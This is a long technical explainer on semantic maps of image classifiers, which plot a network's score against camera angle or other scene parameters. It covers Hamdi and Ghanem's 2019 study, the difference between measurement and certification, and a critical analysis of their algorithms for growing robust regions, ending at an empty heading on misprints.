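# Semantic maps of image classifiers: measuring robustness to meaningful image changes, and what it takes to certify it

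## What a semantic map measures and what a certificate asserts

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and picks one label for it from a fixed list. A semantic map is a plot of the classifier's score for the correct label against something meaningful in the scene, such as the direction of the camera, the lighting or the thickness of fog. Hamdi and Ghanem (2019), in *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, drew such maps for several well-known classifiers, and their first example is a teapot. They placed a three-dimensional model of a plain teapot in front of a virtual camera, moved the camera around it in a circle, and recorded the score that InceptionV3, a 2015 network from Google, gave to the label "teapot". A small turn of the camera took that score from 100% to almost 0%. People in the lab recognised the teapot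 from every angle. (Roboticists also use "semantic map" for a spatial map with labelled rooms and objects, which is not the sense meant here.)

A map like this comes from testing the classifier at chosen angles. A certificate is a proof that the classifier's answer is correct at every angle in some range, including angles nobody tested. People who write about robustness sometimes confuse the two.

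### The function behind the map

To a computer a picture is a list of numbers, one per pixel in a grey image and three per pixel in a colour one, each scaled to lie between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright). The classifier C turns that list into K raw outputs s_1, …, s_K, one for each label it knows. A last step, the softmax, converts them into positive scores that add up to 1:

score of label j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_K))

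The classifier's answer is the label with the highest score. The formula doesn't guarantee that answers with a score of 0.9 are correct nine times out of ten, even though the scores look like probabilities.

A semantic parameter is a number that controls something meaningful in the image. Hamdi and Ghanem use two: the azimuth, which is the camera's angle around the object, and the elevation, its angle above the horizontal. The symbol u stands for the whole set of parameters at once, and Ω for the range under study, which in their two-parameter maps runs from 0° to 360° in azimuth and from −10° to 90° in elevation. A renderer R is a program that turns a described scene and a value of u into an image. S_z is the three-dimensional shape of an object whose true label is z. With these pieces Hamdi and Ghanem define

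f(u) = C_z(R(S_z, u))

The formula reads from the inside out. The renderer draws the shape S_z as the camera would see it under the parameters u. The classifier scores the resulting image for every label, and the subscript z keeps only the score of the true one. The result lies between 0 and 1. The shape, the label and the network all stay the same while u moves, and the semantic map is the plot of f over Ω: a curve if u is the azimuth alone, a coloured sheet if u is azimuth and elevation together. The teapot curve rests on 180 values of the azimuth, or one every two degrees. (Every further parameter multiplies the number of images needed.)

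A map of scores is not quite a map of right and wrong answers. If f(u) is above one half, the true label must win, because all the others share less than half between them. Below one half it depends on the competition. With a thousand labels, a score of 0.2 can win if the rest is spread thinly, and a score of 0.45 loses to a rival at 0.5. What decides correctness is the margin, the gap between the true label and its strongest rival:

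m(u) = C_z(R(S_z, u)) − max over j ≠ z of C_j(R(S_z, u))

The answer is correct exactly when m(u) is positive. Maps usually plot f, and proofs usually concern m.

### Pixel changes and semantic changes

Much of the research on robust classifiers grew up around a different kind of change. Take a photograph x₀ and let an adversary alter every pixel, each by at most some small amount ε. The allowed images form the set

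{x : |x_i − x₀_i| ≤ ε for every pixel i}

which mathematicians call a ball around x₀. (This version caps the largest single change. Others cap the sum of the changes or their Euclidean length.) The worry behind it is an attacker who knows the network and computes a faint noise pattern that flips the answer. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a systematic survey of certified robustness, concentrate on this setting because its methods are the best developed. Hamdi and Ghanem's case for looking elsewhere is that such noise rarely arises by itself, whereas cameras move and light changes all the time.

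Turning a camera changes an image's pixels a lot but its meaning very little. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) followed one pixel in a picture of a traffic sign as the camera turned through ten degrees, and it went from black to white and then to grey. Other pixels near the edges of the sign can change in the same way, but a single number, the angle from 0 to 10 degrees, describes the whole change. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so the images that the turn can produce form a curve in a space with that many dimensions.

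Covering that curve with a pixel ball would require an ε close to 1, because a pixel can go from black to white. A ball of that size contains nearly every picture with those dimensions, including television static, a blank sheet and a different traffic sign. No classifier that can tell signs apart gives the same answer on all of them, so the proof fails however well the classifier handles the actual turn. Durand and colleagues object to large pixel balls for the same reason. A small ball leaves out almost all of the turn, so a proof about it does not cover the rest. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work which found that a network can resist bounded pixel noise and still fail when the picture is spatially distorted.

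The remedy is to describe the set of images by the parameters that generate it. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, write the change as a function g(x₀, u) of the original image x₀ and the parameters u, and measure its size in u, not in pixels. Rotating a picture in its own plane takes one parameter, and adjusting brightness and contrast takes two. Pixel noise is the special case with one parameter per pixel. These changes all start from an existing photograph, but a photograph of a teapot does not show the teapot's far side, so Hamdi and Ghanem need a three-dimensional shape and a renderer.

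### Points tried and points covered

Suppose someone renders the teapot at 0°, 2°, 4°, 6°, 8° and 10° and the score is high each time. It is tempting to slide from one claim to another:

- The score was high at the points tried.
- The answer is correct at every point of this set.

The first claim is a measurement on six images, while the second covers all of the infinitely many angles between 0° and 10°. A finer grid still leaves angles untested. Mohapatra and colleagues imagine an attacker who sweeps a rotation from 0° to 90° in a million steps. Even if the classifier answers correctly at 30° and at the next step, 30.00009°, an angle in between could still fool it. Such a failure seems unlikely, but ruling it out requires a limit on how fast the classifier's output can change with the angle, and the grid doesn't provide one.

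The exception is a parameter that takes only finitely many values, such as a shift of the image by a whole number of pixels, because trying every value is then a proof. Mohapatra and colleagues use this method for shifts and for square patches that cover part of the image.

Measurement can also disprove a claim about all angles, because a single failure is enough. The collapse of the teapot's score shows that InceptionV3 does not recognise this teapot from every angle.

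A certificate establishes the second claim. For a stated set U of parameter values, it is a proof that

m(u) > 0 for every u in U

The international standard on formal methods for neural networks, ISO/IEC (2023), gives the example of requiring a network that correctly labels a photograph "car" to give the same label to every rotation of it within 5 degrees. The standard states that such a criterion must hold over a whole domain, not just for a set of examples, and that a guarantee tied to one image does not extend to other images. Similarly, a proof about a rendered object applies only to the specific shape, network and renderer it covers.

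A statistical guarantee falls between a measurement and a certificate. It holds with a stated confidence because it rests on random samples. If a classifier is correct at 3,000 angles drawn independently and uniformly from a ten-degree range, we can say with 95% confidence that it fails at fewer than one in a thousand angles in that range. This covers angles nobody drew, but it still allows failures, such as a band of angles just under a hundredth of a degree wide. The guarantee also depends on the distribution the angles are drawn from. The calculation does not apply to Hamdi and Ghanem's 180 azimuths, because they lie on a grid.

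The word "probabilistic" also has a second meaning. When Li and colleagues speak of probabilistic verification, the claim still covers every point of the set, but the method is random and may wrongly approve a set that contains a failure, with a small probability fixed in advance, such as 0.1%. Both kinds of claim count as statistical guarantees here, but "at most 0.1% of the angles fail" is a different guarantee from "no angle fails, unless this run was one of the 0.1% that go wrong".

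ISO/IEC makes much the same distinction. Statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system keeps its performance under varying conditions, but proving it takes formal analysis. A draft companion standard on statistical methods, ISO/IEC (2025), adds that sampling can explore those conditions more widely, and treats the two approaches as complementary. That seems right, because a proof covering ten degrees of azimuth can't show that failures start at ninety.

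The vocabulary in the literature is looser. Wang and colleagues otherwise separate testing from verification with some care in their survey, but they write that Hamdi and Ghanem "verified" semantic robustness. Hamdi and Ghanem did not prove robustness, and Mohapatra and colleagues note that turning the maps into a verification method was outside the scope of Hamdi and Ghanem's paper.

### Sound, complete and over-approximation

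A verifier is a program that bounds a neural network's output over a whole set of inputs. When used to check whether the classifier is correct throughout U, it can return a proof, a counterexample (a specific u where the classifier is wrong) or an inconclusive result.

A method is *sound* if it never declares a region safe when the region contains a failure. It may still fail to certify many regions that are safe. A program that always answers "don't know" is sound, so soundness alone doesn't make a method useful. Treating a patch of high scores on a semantic map as proof that the patch is safe would be unsound, even if it were usually right.

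A verifier's soundness is relative to the mathematical model of the network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) misleads every sound verifier its authors knew of by exploiting the difference between a network in full-precision arithmetic and the deployed network, where rounding can differ.

A method is *complete* if, given enough time, it always settles whether the property holds. An incomplete method may stop without an answer. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) uses a similar definition, which requires a proof or a counterexample in finite time for any network. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) lists termination as a separate property, so completeness there means never answering "unknown" and never reporting a violation that does not exist.

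The phrase "no false positives" is best avoided because papers use it for different properties. *FAME* (2026) uses it for soundness, while *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses it for completeness. The two papers agree on the substance, but *FAME* counts a certified property as the positive result and the 2022 paper counts an alarm.

An *over-approximation* is a set that contains everything that can occur and usually some things that cannot. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes how verifiers use one. They enclose all the outputs the network can produce in a larger, simpler set and find the worst value in that set. If that value satisfies the requirement, so do all the real outputs. If it does not, the real outputs might still satisfy the requirement, because the worst value may be one the network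 cannot produce.

Suppose the teapot's true margin never falls below 0.2 over a ten-degree turn. A verifier that encloses the outputs loosely might give a lower bound of only −0.1. That bound is correct, but it proves neither robustness nor failure, since the negative values may belong to outputs that never occur. A tighter enclosure of the same classifier's outputs might give a lower bound of 0.05, which would certify the range. The oversized pixel ball around the traffic sign over-approximates the images instead of the outputs, and it fails for the same reason.

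Over-approximation therefore keeps a method sound but makes it incomplete, unless something else compensates for the imprecision. Researchers accept this because exact answers take so much computation. For networks built from the common ReLU unit, which replaces negative numbers with zero, exact verification is NP-complete, which means it belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient general method. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, the largest dataset that complete methods handled was CIFAR-10, a collection of images 32 pixels square. Incomplete but deterministic methods handled a reduced version of ImageNet, the photograph collection on which the teapot's classifiers were trained. Only probabilistic methods handled the full ImageNet, and they certify a modified classifier that averages its answers over many noisy copies of the image.

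## Building a semantic map and reading it

Before drawing a semantic map, a researcher must choose which parameters to vary and how far, which objects to show, which renderer to use, which networks to test and how closely to space the points. All of these choices affect the map, so a patch of low scores may come from the set-up rather than the classifier.

### Parameters and ranges

Hamdi and Ghanem varied only the camera's azimuth and elevation and kept the object in the centre of the frame. The score also depends on the settings they held fixed, which don't appear in the formula f(u). A classifier that recognises a centred chair from every side may still miss a chair half out of the frame, and these maps cannot show that failure.

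Other parameters work just as well. *MAPS* (2026), a set of rendered objects for probing vision models, has nine adjustable scene parameters. One of its maps shows the score for one 3D model of a strawberry as the camera's azimuth and the background hue both vary.

The range matters too, because a map that stops at an elevation of −10° leaves out nearly all views from below. The omission hardly matters for bathtubs, but the mapped classes include aeroplanes, which people on the ground mostly see from below. Hamdi and Ghanem held the elevation at 35° for their maps of azimuth alone. Each of these curves is one horizontal slice through the two-parameter map, so a hole at an elevation of 80° won't appear in it.

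A flat sheet also distorts the space of views, much as a flat map of the world enlarges the polar regions. When the elevation is 90° the camera sits directly above the object, and changing the azimuth only rotates the picture, so a single camera position fills the entire top edge of the map. The area of a band on a sphere is proportional to the difference between the sines of its two elevations. Views from above 60° therefore make up

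(sin 90° − sin 60°) / (sin 90° − sin(−10°)) ≈ 0.11

or 11% of the directions in the range, but they take up 30% of the map. Any average over the map gives overhead views more than two and a half times the weight they would have if all directions counted equally.

### Objects

The objects come from ShapeNet, a public library of 3D models. Hamdi and Ghanem took ten shapes from each of ten classes: aeroplane, bathtub, bench, bottle, chair, cup, piano, rifle, toilet and vase. Each class had to be in ImageNet, and ResNet50, one of the four networks tested, had to give the correct label an average score of at least 0.1 over the map.

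Some such filter is necessary because a shape that no classifier recognises gives an empty map, and nobody can tell whether the classifier or the three-dimensional model caused this. The threshold is also low, since a shape passes if it scores 1 on a tenth of the map and 0 everywhere else.

Choosing the test shapes by one network's results biases the comparison in that network's favor. Suppose two equally good networks each average 0.5 on 70% of shapes and 0.02 on the other 30%, and their failures are independent. If a researcher keeps only the shapes that the first network passes, that network averages 0.5 on them. The second averages 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.02, or about 0.36, and looks clearly worse.

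The real effect is probably smaller than in this example, because every network is likely to misclassify a badly made chair. Still, it favours ResNet50, which ranks first of the four networks in Hamdi and Ghanem's robustness score. Repeating the selection with each of the other networks would show how much of that lead depends on the selection.

### Views in which the label is doubtful

A low score counts against a classifier only if the picture contains enough information to name the object. A bottle or vase seen from directly above may look like little more than a disc. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses the established term "accidental" for viewpoints that hide an object's three-dimensional structure, such as an edge-on view of a painting. It distinguishes these from views that are informative but rare in the training images.

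To find both kinds, they rendered 8,200 household objects from 72 directions each and measured how much a model's features (the list of numbers it converts an image into) changed between neighbouring views. They flagged roughly the 3% of views with the largest changes as unstable, then used an automatic clustering method to split these into two groups. On inspection, one group contained mostly accidental views and the other mostly unusual ones.

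CLIP, a model from OpenAI that matches images with text, had the correct label among its top five guesses for 69% of the stable views, 43% of the unusual ones and 3% of the accidental ones. The line between unusual and accidental views is rough, though. A human annotator's judgement of which views were accidental matched the models' grouping 78% of the time on average, but matched CLIP's grouping only 69% of the time.

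Hamdi and Ghanem checked the teapot views with people, but they report no such check for the 100 mapped shapes. Some of the low scores in their maps may therefore come from views that people would also struggle to recognize. Such views are most likely at the top of the map, which the flat projection also enlarges. A mapmaker could show the renders to people and grey out the views they can't name.

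### Renderer and networks

Hamdi and Ghanem drew the shapes with the Neural Mesh Renderer, which represents an object as a mesh of small flat faces. The renderer is differentiable, so it can also compute gradients, which describe how the image changes when a parameter changes slightly. A map requires only scores, so any renderer would have worked, but they wanted the gradients for one of their methods of finding robust regions.

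Every score on the map belongs to a network and a renderer together. If the rendered cups lack some texture or gloss that a network relies on, its score drops at all angles. Views that were already weak then fall below the threshold, and the holes widen although the angles themselves are no harder. (Whether scores on renders predict scores on photographs takes separate experiments to find out.)

The four networks are AlexNet, VGG-11, ResNet50 and InceptionV3, all in their standard PyTorch versions. They date from 2012 to 2015, and their error rates on ImageNet photographs range from 43% for AlexNet to 23% for InceptionV3. All four were trained on ImageNet, so a difference between two of their maps must come from something other than the training data, such as the network's design or how it was trained. All four are also convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, whereas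 newer classifiers often work differently.

### Spacing and cost

Hamdi and Ghanem describe the spacing of the two-parameter maps as a "3×3 grid". This evidently means a point every three degrees in each direction, because that gives 360/3 × 100/3 = 4,000 points, and they report about 4,000 forward passes (runs of a network on one image) per network and shape. With four networks and 100 shapes, the total is 1.6 million passes.

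A total of 1.6 million is modest, but it grows exponentially with the number of parameters. If each of n parameters needs N points, the full grid has N^n points. The teapot curve used N = 180. The table shows how long a full grid with that spacing would take for one network and one shape, assuming a computer renders and classifies 10,000 images per second.

| Parameters | Images | Time |
|---|---|---|
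| 1 | 180 | 0.02 seconds |
| 2 | 32,400 | 3 seconds |
| 3 | 5.8 million | 10 minutes |
| 4 | 1.05 billion | 29 hours |
| 5 | 189 billion | 7 months |
| 6 | 3.4 × 10^13 | 108 years |
| 8 | 1.1 × 10^18 | 3.5 million years |

Faster hardware helps little, since a computer 180 times as fast can map only one more parameter in the same time. A coarser grid helps more. With ten points per parameter, eight parameters need only 100 million images, which take just under three hours. But neighbouring azimuths are then 36° apart, and the teapot's score can collapse within a small fraction of that angle.

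In practice, people map two parameters and fix the rest. The strawberry map in *MAPS* has 100 steps in each direction, or 10,000 images. Its azimuths are 3.6° apart, slightly coarser than in 2019. Using 100 steps for each of its nine parameters would take 10^18 images. Hamdi and Ghanem instead start from a single point and grow a box of high scores around it. This takes far less computation but doesn't show the whole space.

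### Plateaus, edges and traps

Hamdi and Ghanem colour their maps blue where the network recognises the object and red where it does not. The left and right edges of a map join, because 0° and 360° are the same azimuth, so red patches at both edges may be a single red region.

A wide blue plateau means the camera can move a long way in any direction, at least between the tested points, without much effect on the score. The arrangement of the red matters as well as its total area. If a network fails on one large block of views, such as all those from behind the piano, an engineer can find the block with a few tests and keep the camera out of it. The same area of red scattered in small spots across a blue plateau is much harder to find or avoid. Hamdi and Ghanem call a small area of failure a semantic trap when the classifier is confident and right in the area around it.

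Hamdi and Ghanem's clearest example is InceptionV3's map for a chair. The network's confidence is very high over much of the map but drops sharply inside some of these high-confidence areas. This happens less in the cup's map, which they link to the chair's more complex shape. Someone who tested only a few angles of this chair could easily get near-perfect scores each time and conclude that InceptionV3 recognizes it reliably.

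How dangerous a trap is depends partly on the scores of the other labels, which the map doesn't show. A score near zero for "chair" may mean that the network gives 0.95 to a wrong label, or that no label gets more than 0.05. A system that rejects low-confidence answers would accept the wrong answer in the first case but catch the failure in the second. Recording the top label and its score along with f would distinguish the two cases without extra forward passes.

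Hamdi and Ghanem conclude that more confident networks tend to create traps inside their confident regions. This is a broad claim to base on four networks, especially since the main example comes from just one of them, InceptionV3. Part of the pattern could also come from the softmax. Suppose there are only two labels, and the raw output for "chair" is 1 higher than the other at one angle and 1 lower at another. The softmax scores for "chair" are then 0.73 and 0.27. Multiplying all the raw outputs by 3 changes these scores to 0.95 and 0.05 without changing any of the network's answers. A network with sharper scores will therefore seem to have deeper traps even when it makes the same mistakes. A map that marks only right and wrong answers, using the sign of the margin m(u), removes this effect.

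Symmetry is a useful check on a map. Most chairs have matching left and right halves, so the view from 40° to the left mirrors the view from 40° to the right, and the two halves of the map should roughly match. If they don't, either the network treats mirror images differently or something in the scene, such as the lighting, is asymmetric. A plain round vase looks the same from every azimuth, so its map should consist of horizontal bands. Hamdi and Ghanem find symmetric patterns in their averaged maps and attribute them to the symmetry of the objects.

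### Averaged maps and gaps in ImageNet

One map shows how one network handles one shape. To describe a whole class, Hamdi and Ghanem average the maps of its ten shapes for each network. They observe that every network then has its own "signature", although the signatures within a class also resemble each other. They average again over the networks to get what they call a Data Semantic Map. If c runs over the M networks and S over the ten shapes of class z, the value at each point is

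D_z(u) = (1 / 10M) × sum over c and S of f_{c,S}(u)

Each network has different peculiarities, so averaging should largely cancel them and leave the effect of what the networks share, above all the ImageNet photographs. ImageNet probably has many pictures of the class from directions where D_z is high and few from directions where it is low. Hamdi and Ghanem suggest that ImageNet may have no pictures of cups from some angles.

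Photographs cover some directions better than others. Photographers tend to choose an object's typical viewpoints, and *How useful is photo-realistic rendering for visual learning?* (2016) points out that training sets built from real images therefore contain too many of them. *Attribute Descent* (2022) found that in one collection of images the camera was usually level with the aeroplanes, buses and skateboards but above or below the knives. Even *Every9D-22M* (2026), which samples 200 frames from each video of an everyday object, leans slightly towards frontal and mildly elevated views.

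The inference from a hole in the average to a gap in ImageNet is weaker, partly because a low average doesn't establish that the networks share a hole. With four networks, an average of 0.25 can mean that all of them score 0.25, or that one scores 1 and the other three score 0. The highest score among the networks at each point would be a better test, because it is low only where all of them fail.

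Even a hole that all the networks share may have a cause other than the training photographs. Averaging removes the differences between the networks but keeps everything they have in common. All four are convolutional and are tested on the same renders of the same shapes. If a cup seen from above is hard to identify, it is hard for all four, however many such pictures ImageNet contains.

Michalkiewicz and colleagues provide some evidence that this matters. They compared which views nine models found unstable, measuring the overlap between two models as the number of views both flagged divided by the number at least one flagged. The average overlap was 0.52 for accidental views but only 0.12 for unusual ones, so the models agreed more on holes that come from an object's geometry than on holes that come from unfamiliarity. This doesn't refute Hamdi and Ghanem, because the nine models were trained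 on various image collections, which may have lacked different views. Four networks trained on the same photographs could well share the holes left by missing views, so agreement alone doesn't show whether a hole comes from geometry or unfamiliarity.

The paper's main text uses the maps to suggest a "possibility" about ImageNet, but some appendix captions state flatly that common data bias causes the similarity between networks. The evidence supports only the more cautious wording.

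A more direct check is to count how often each view appears in the photographs, and the data for this existed before the maps did. For *ObjectNet3D* (2016), Xiang, Kim and colleagues matched three-dimensional shapes to objects in 90,127 images, nearly all from ImageNet, which gave the azimuth and elevation of each object. Their supplementary material plots the viewpoints for 100 categories, including every mapped class except the vase. Hamdi and Ghanem did not compare these plots with the Data Semantic Maps, but laying one over the other would show whether the holes fall where photographs are scarce.

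It would need care where a class has few images or its objects are round. Dividing the map into squares of 10° by 10° gives 360 squares. The 14,042 annotated chairs would average 39 per square, but the 835 bathtubs only about two, so an empty square would mean little for bathtubs. Round objects have no natural azimuth. *ImageNet3D* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), a newer set of pose labels for more than 86,000 objects in ImageNet pictures, follows earlier datasets in giving every bottle an azimuth of zero. A plot of its bottles would therefore show gaps at all other azimuths, purely because of the labelling. For objects with a clear front, the labels seem good enough for coarse counts. *Ultimate3D* (2026) sorted ImageNet3D's labels into eight directions and found 97.5% agreement with an older dataset on the 1,109 images that the two datasets share.

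Even if the holes did line up with the views that are scarce in ImageNet, scarcity might not be the cause. Photographers avoid angles from which an object is hard to make out, so the scarce views would tend to be the difficult ones anyway.

Separating the two causes requires controlling what the network sees in training. *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (2020) uses datasets suited to this. One contains 15,000 images of five car models, with the azimuth divided into five ranges, which gives 25 combinations of model and direction to include or withhold. For the cup, one could train a network on ImageNet plus extra pictures taken from inside the hole, and a second on ImageNet plus the same number from elsewhere. If the hole closes only in the first network, missing views are a good explanation for it. If it stays open in both, the cause probably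 lies in the renders, the network's design or the view itself.

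## Growing robust regions and scoring a network by their size

To avoid computing a full grid, Hamdi and Ghanem pick a starting point u₀, place a tiny box around it and push the sides outward while the classifier keeps recognising the object. The final size of the box indicates how far the parameters can move from u₀ before recognition fails. They average this size over several starting points and many object shapes to give each network a single score. InceptionV3, the most accurate of their four networks, has the lowest score.

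### What counts as a robust region

With n parameters, the box D contains every u whose coordinates satisfy a_i ≤ u_i ≤ b_i. Hamdi and Ghanem call D a robust region around u₀ if it contains u₀ and meets two conditions:

- average of f over D ≥ 1 − ε_m
- variance of f over D ≤ ε_v

Both thresholds are small. With ε_m = 0.05, for example, the score must average at least 0.95. The variance condition limits how much the score may vary around its average, but it often adds little, because a score between 0 and 1 that averages at least 0.95 can't have a variance above 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Both conditions apply to the box as a whole, so a robust region can contain points where the classifier is wrong.

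An adversarial region, by contrast, is a box where the average score is at most ε_m and the variance is at most ε_v. The paper prints the second condition as variance ≥ ε_v, which must be a slip. Hamdi and Ghanem say that an adversarial region of f is a robust region of 1 − f, and f and 1 − f have the same variance, so the condition has to be variance ≤ ε_v for both kinds of region. The printed version would exclude a region where the score is zero everywhere, because its variance is zero.

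The definition doesn't fix the size of the box, because any small enough box around a well-recognised point satisfies it. The algorithms determine the size without using the thresholds ε_m and ε_v. Neither appears in the update rules, and the paper's list of settings gives no value for either, so checking whether a finished box satisfies the definition is a separate step.

### Growing an interval

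With one parameter the box is an interval from a to b. Hamdi and Ghanem write down a loss L(a, b) that should be low for a good interval, then lower it by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each end a little in the direction that reduces L:

a ← a − η ∂L/∂a
b ← b − η ∂L/∂b

They set the step size η to 0.1 and take 800 steps.

The obvious aim is to make the area under f between a and b as large as possible. Moving b to the right adds area at the rate f(b), and moving a to the left adds it at the rate f(a). But a softmax score is never exactly zero, so more width always means more area and the interval keeps growing. The "naive" loss therefore adds a penalty on width:

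L = −∫_a^b f(u) du + (λ/2)(b − a)²
∂L/∂a = f(a) − λ(b − a)
∂L/∂b = −f(b) + λ(b − a)

Both ends stop when f(a) = f(b) = λ(b − a), so the final width is the score at the ends divided by λ. Since the score can't exceed 1, the width can't exceed 1/λ. Hamdi and Ghanem use λ = 0.1, which limits the naive interval's final width to 10 units, or 10° if the azimuth is in degrees, even when the classifier recognises the object from every side.

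This explains why, in the paper's plots, the naive method returned different intervals when it started from different points of the same robust region. The paper attributes the difference to local optima. On a flat plateau with a score of 1, every interval 10° wide has the same loss. A start at 120° ends with 115° to 125° and a start at 140° ends with 135° to 145°, and we learn little about the plateau from either interval.

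### Comparing the inside with the border

Their other two losses compare the interval with a thin border around it, an idea from video analysis. Shou, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *AutoLoc*, located actions in videos by searching for a stretch of time in which the score for the action is high inside and low just outside. Hamdi and Ghanem put an outer interval from A to B around the inner one:

A = a − α(b − a)/2
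B = b + α(b − a)/2

With α = 0.05, the border on each side is 2.5% as wide as the interval. They want the area under f in the border to be small relative to the area inside. Ratios are awkward to minimise, so they turn to Dinkelbach's method, which minimises "border − λ × inside" instead. (This λ has nothing to do with the penalty above.) The two problems have the same solution when λ equals the smallest ratio that any interval achieves. Hamdi and Ghanem set λ = 1 "to simplify the problem", which makes it a different problem, because even on a flat plateau the ratio is only 0.05. The resulting loss is

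L = ∫_A^B f(u) du − 2∫_a^b f(u) du

Moving b one unit to the right moves B by 1 + α/2 to the right and A by α/2 to the left, and the rules follow:

∂L/∂a = −(1 + α/2) f(A) − (α/2) f(B) + 2f(a)
∂L/∂b = (1 + α/2) f(B) + (α/2) f(A) − 2f(b)

This is called the black-box version because it needs only the network's scores, not its gradients. Where the score stays at 1, each end of the interval advances 0.095 units per step. After 800 steps the interval is at most about 152 units wide, so it cannot cover the full 360° for any classifier.

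A reader might expect the right-hand end to stop roughly where the classifier stops recognising the object. The rule gives a much lower score. Suppose that f does not rise between b and B, so that f(B) ≤ f(b). Setting ∂L/∂b to zero then requires

f(b) ≤ (α/2) f(A) / (1 − α/2) ≤ 0.026

The end therefore keeps moving down the slope at least until the score falls to 2.6%. It can stop earlier only if f rises again just ahead to roughly twice its value at b, as it would near the far wall of a trap.

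The position of a slope's foot depends on the map and not on the starting point, which fits Hamdi and Ghanem's observation that the black-box method finds the same interval from 120° as from 140°. This agreement shows only that the method is consistent. The interval still includes the whole slope and views that the classifier gets wrong.

The loss in Shou and colleagues' *AutoLoc* behaves differently from Hamdi and Ghanem's, although Hamdi and Ghanem describe the two as similar. *AutoLoc* subtracts the average score inside the interval from the average score in the border, whereas Hamdi and Ghanem subtract areas under the score curve. If both ends of the interval have reached a stretch where the score stays at 0.05, extending the interval lowers its average score, so the *AutoLoc* loss pushes the ends back. The area inside still grows, so Hamdi and Ghanem's loss keeps pushing the ends slowly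 outward.

Using averages also has a drawback: a tiny interval in the middle of a flat plateau has the same average inside and at its border, so nothing makes it grow. Shou and colleagues avoid this by starting from preset segments of several lengths. They also treat a few dips inside a high-scoring stretch of video as noise. This is sensible for video but less so for a semantic map, where a dip may be a trap.

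### Adding gradients

Hamdi and Ghanem say that the white-box version should give "more intelligent regions" than ones surrounded by scores near zero. They set λ = α/β, where β is a new constant, and let the border become infinitely thin. After rescaling, the loss becomes

L = −∫_a^b f(u) du + (β/2)(b − a)(f(a) + f(b))

The extra term penalises high scores at the ends, in proportion to the width. Differentiating brings in f′, the slope of the score:

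∂L/∂a = f(a) − (β/2)(f(a) + f(b)) + (β/2)(b − a) f′(a)
∂L/∂b = −f(b) + (β/2)(f(a) + f(b)) + (β/2)(b − a) f′(b)

The slope has to come through both the network and the differentiable renderer.

Where the score falls to the right, f′(b) is negative, so the gradient term pushes b further out. The earlier argument then gives a halting score of at most β/(2 − β), which is about 0.00045 at Hamdi and Ghanem's setting of β = 0.0009. The white-box interval therefore extends to scores even closer to zero than the black-box one does, the opposite of what they wanted. As they note, the rule turns into the naive one without its penalty as β approaches zero. At β = 0.3 the limit would be about 0.18, so the formula could probably do better with a different setting.

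### From intervals to boxes

With two parameters the box is a rectangle. Moving its right side outward adds the integral of f along that side, which would take many renders to measure. Hamdi and Ghanem estimate it with the trapezoidal rule, which multiplies the length of the side by the average score at its two ends. For the naive loss this gives

∂L/∂b₁ ≈ −(b₂ − a₂) × (f(b₁, a₂) + f(b₁, b₂))/2 + λ(b₁ − a₁)

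The other three sides work the same way. In n dimensions, each side has 2^(n−1) corners, and the method multiplies the side's size by the average score at those corners. Neighbouring sides share corners, so one step needs the score at only 2^n points. The black-box loss also needs the scores at the 2^n corners of the outer box, and the white-box loss needs gradients at the corners of the inner box. A backward pass, which computes a gradient, takes somewhat more computation than a forward pass. The table shows the passes needed to grow one box for 800 steps.

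| Method | Passes per step | Two parameters | Eight parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 2^n forward | 3,200 | 204,800 |
| Black-box | 2^(n+1) forward | 6,400 | 409,600 |
| White-box | 2^n forward, 2^n backward | 3,200 of each | 204,800 of each |

With two parameters, growing a box saves no computation. A complete map takes about 4,000 forward passes, and growing a single box within it by the black-box method takes more. The method saves computation when there are more parameters, and with eight the saving is very large.

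Hamdi and Ghanem estimate how many network passes it would take to characterise an eight-parameter space. They assume three robust regions per parameter, as on the teapot curve, and therefore 3⁸ regions in all. Their formula is 500 × 4ⁿ × 3ⁿ passes, which they evaluate as 8 × 10⁸. For n = 8 it gives 2.1 × 10¹¹, because their figure omits a factor of 2⁸ for the number of starting points. At 10,000 images per second, the computation would therefore take eight months instead of a day. Growing boxes is still much faster than evaluating the full grid, which would take 3.5 million years.

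The method doesn't measure the score between the corners. The one-parameter rules are exact, since the "side" of an interval is a single point. With two or more parameters, a side 60° long counts as well recognised if its two ends are. Hamdi and Ghanem bound the error of the trapezoidal rule by 𝕃(b − a)², where 𝕃 is the steepest slope of the score. If the score can fall from 1 to 0 within five degrees, 𝕃 is at least 0.2 and the bound for a 60° side is at least 720, although the integral itself can't exceed 60. They also tried applying the rule to the loss first and differentiating afterwards, but the boxes diverged, which they attribute to large approximation errors.

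The second parameter also changes where the boxes stop. The 10° cap on the naive method disappears, because the area of a square and the penalty on its width both grow with the square of the side. A square box now stops growing where the scores at its corners average λ, which is 0.1. The corresponding limit for the black-box method is 0.028, again assuming that the score isn't rising outward. The naive method's higher limit agrees with Hamdi and Ghanem's remark that it usually finds the smallest regions.

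It also means that a box can grow where there is nothing robust to find. Suppose the starting point lies in a wide, flat area with a score of 0.05. The naive box shrinks to nothing there, as it should. The black-box rule increases both widths by 0.9% per step, so they double about every 78 steps, and 800 steps allow ten doublings. The paper's own comparison of the methods credits the black-box and white-box versions with finding both strong and weak robust regions. Under the formal definition, an area with an average score of 0.05 isn't a robust region of any kind. (The printed algorithms also lack a step that keeps the box inside Ω.)

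With many parameters, the black-box rule can't grow the box at all. On a perfect plateau, the box expands only if (1 + α)ⁿ < 2. With α = 0.05, this fails from n = 15 onward, because most of a high-dimensional box's volume lies near its surface, and even a thin border has more volume than the inside. A smaller α raises the n at which growth fails.

### Misprints in the update rules

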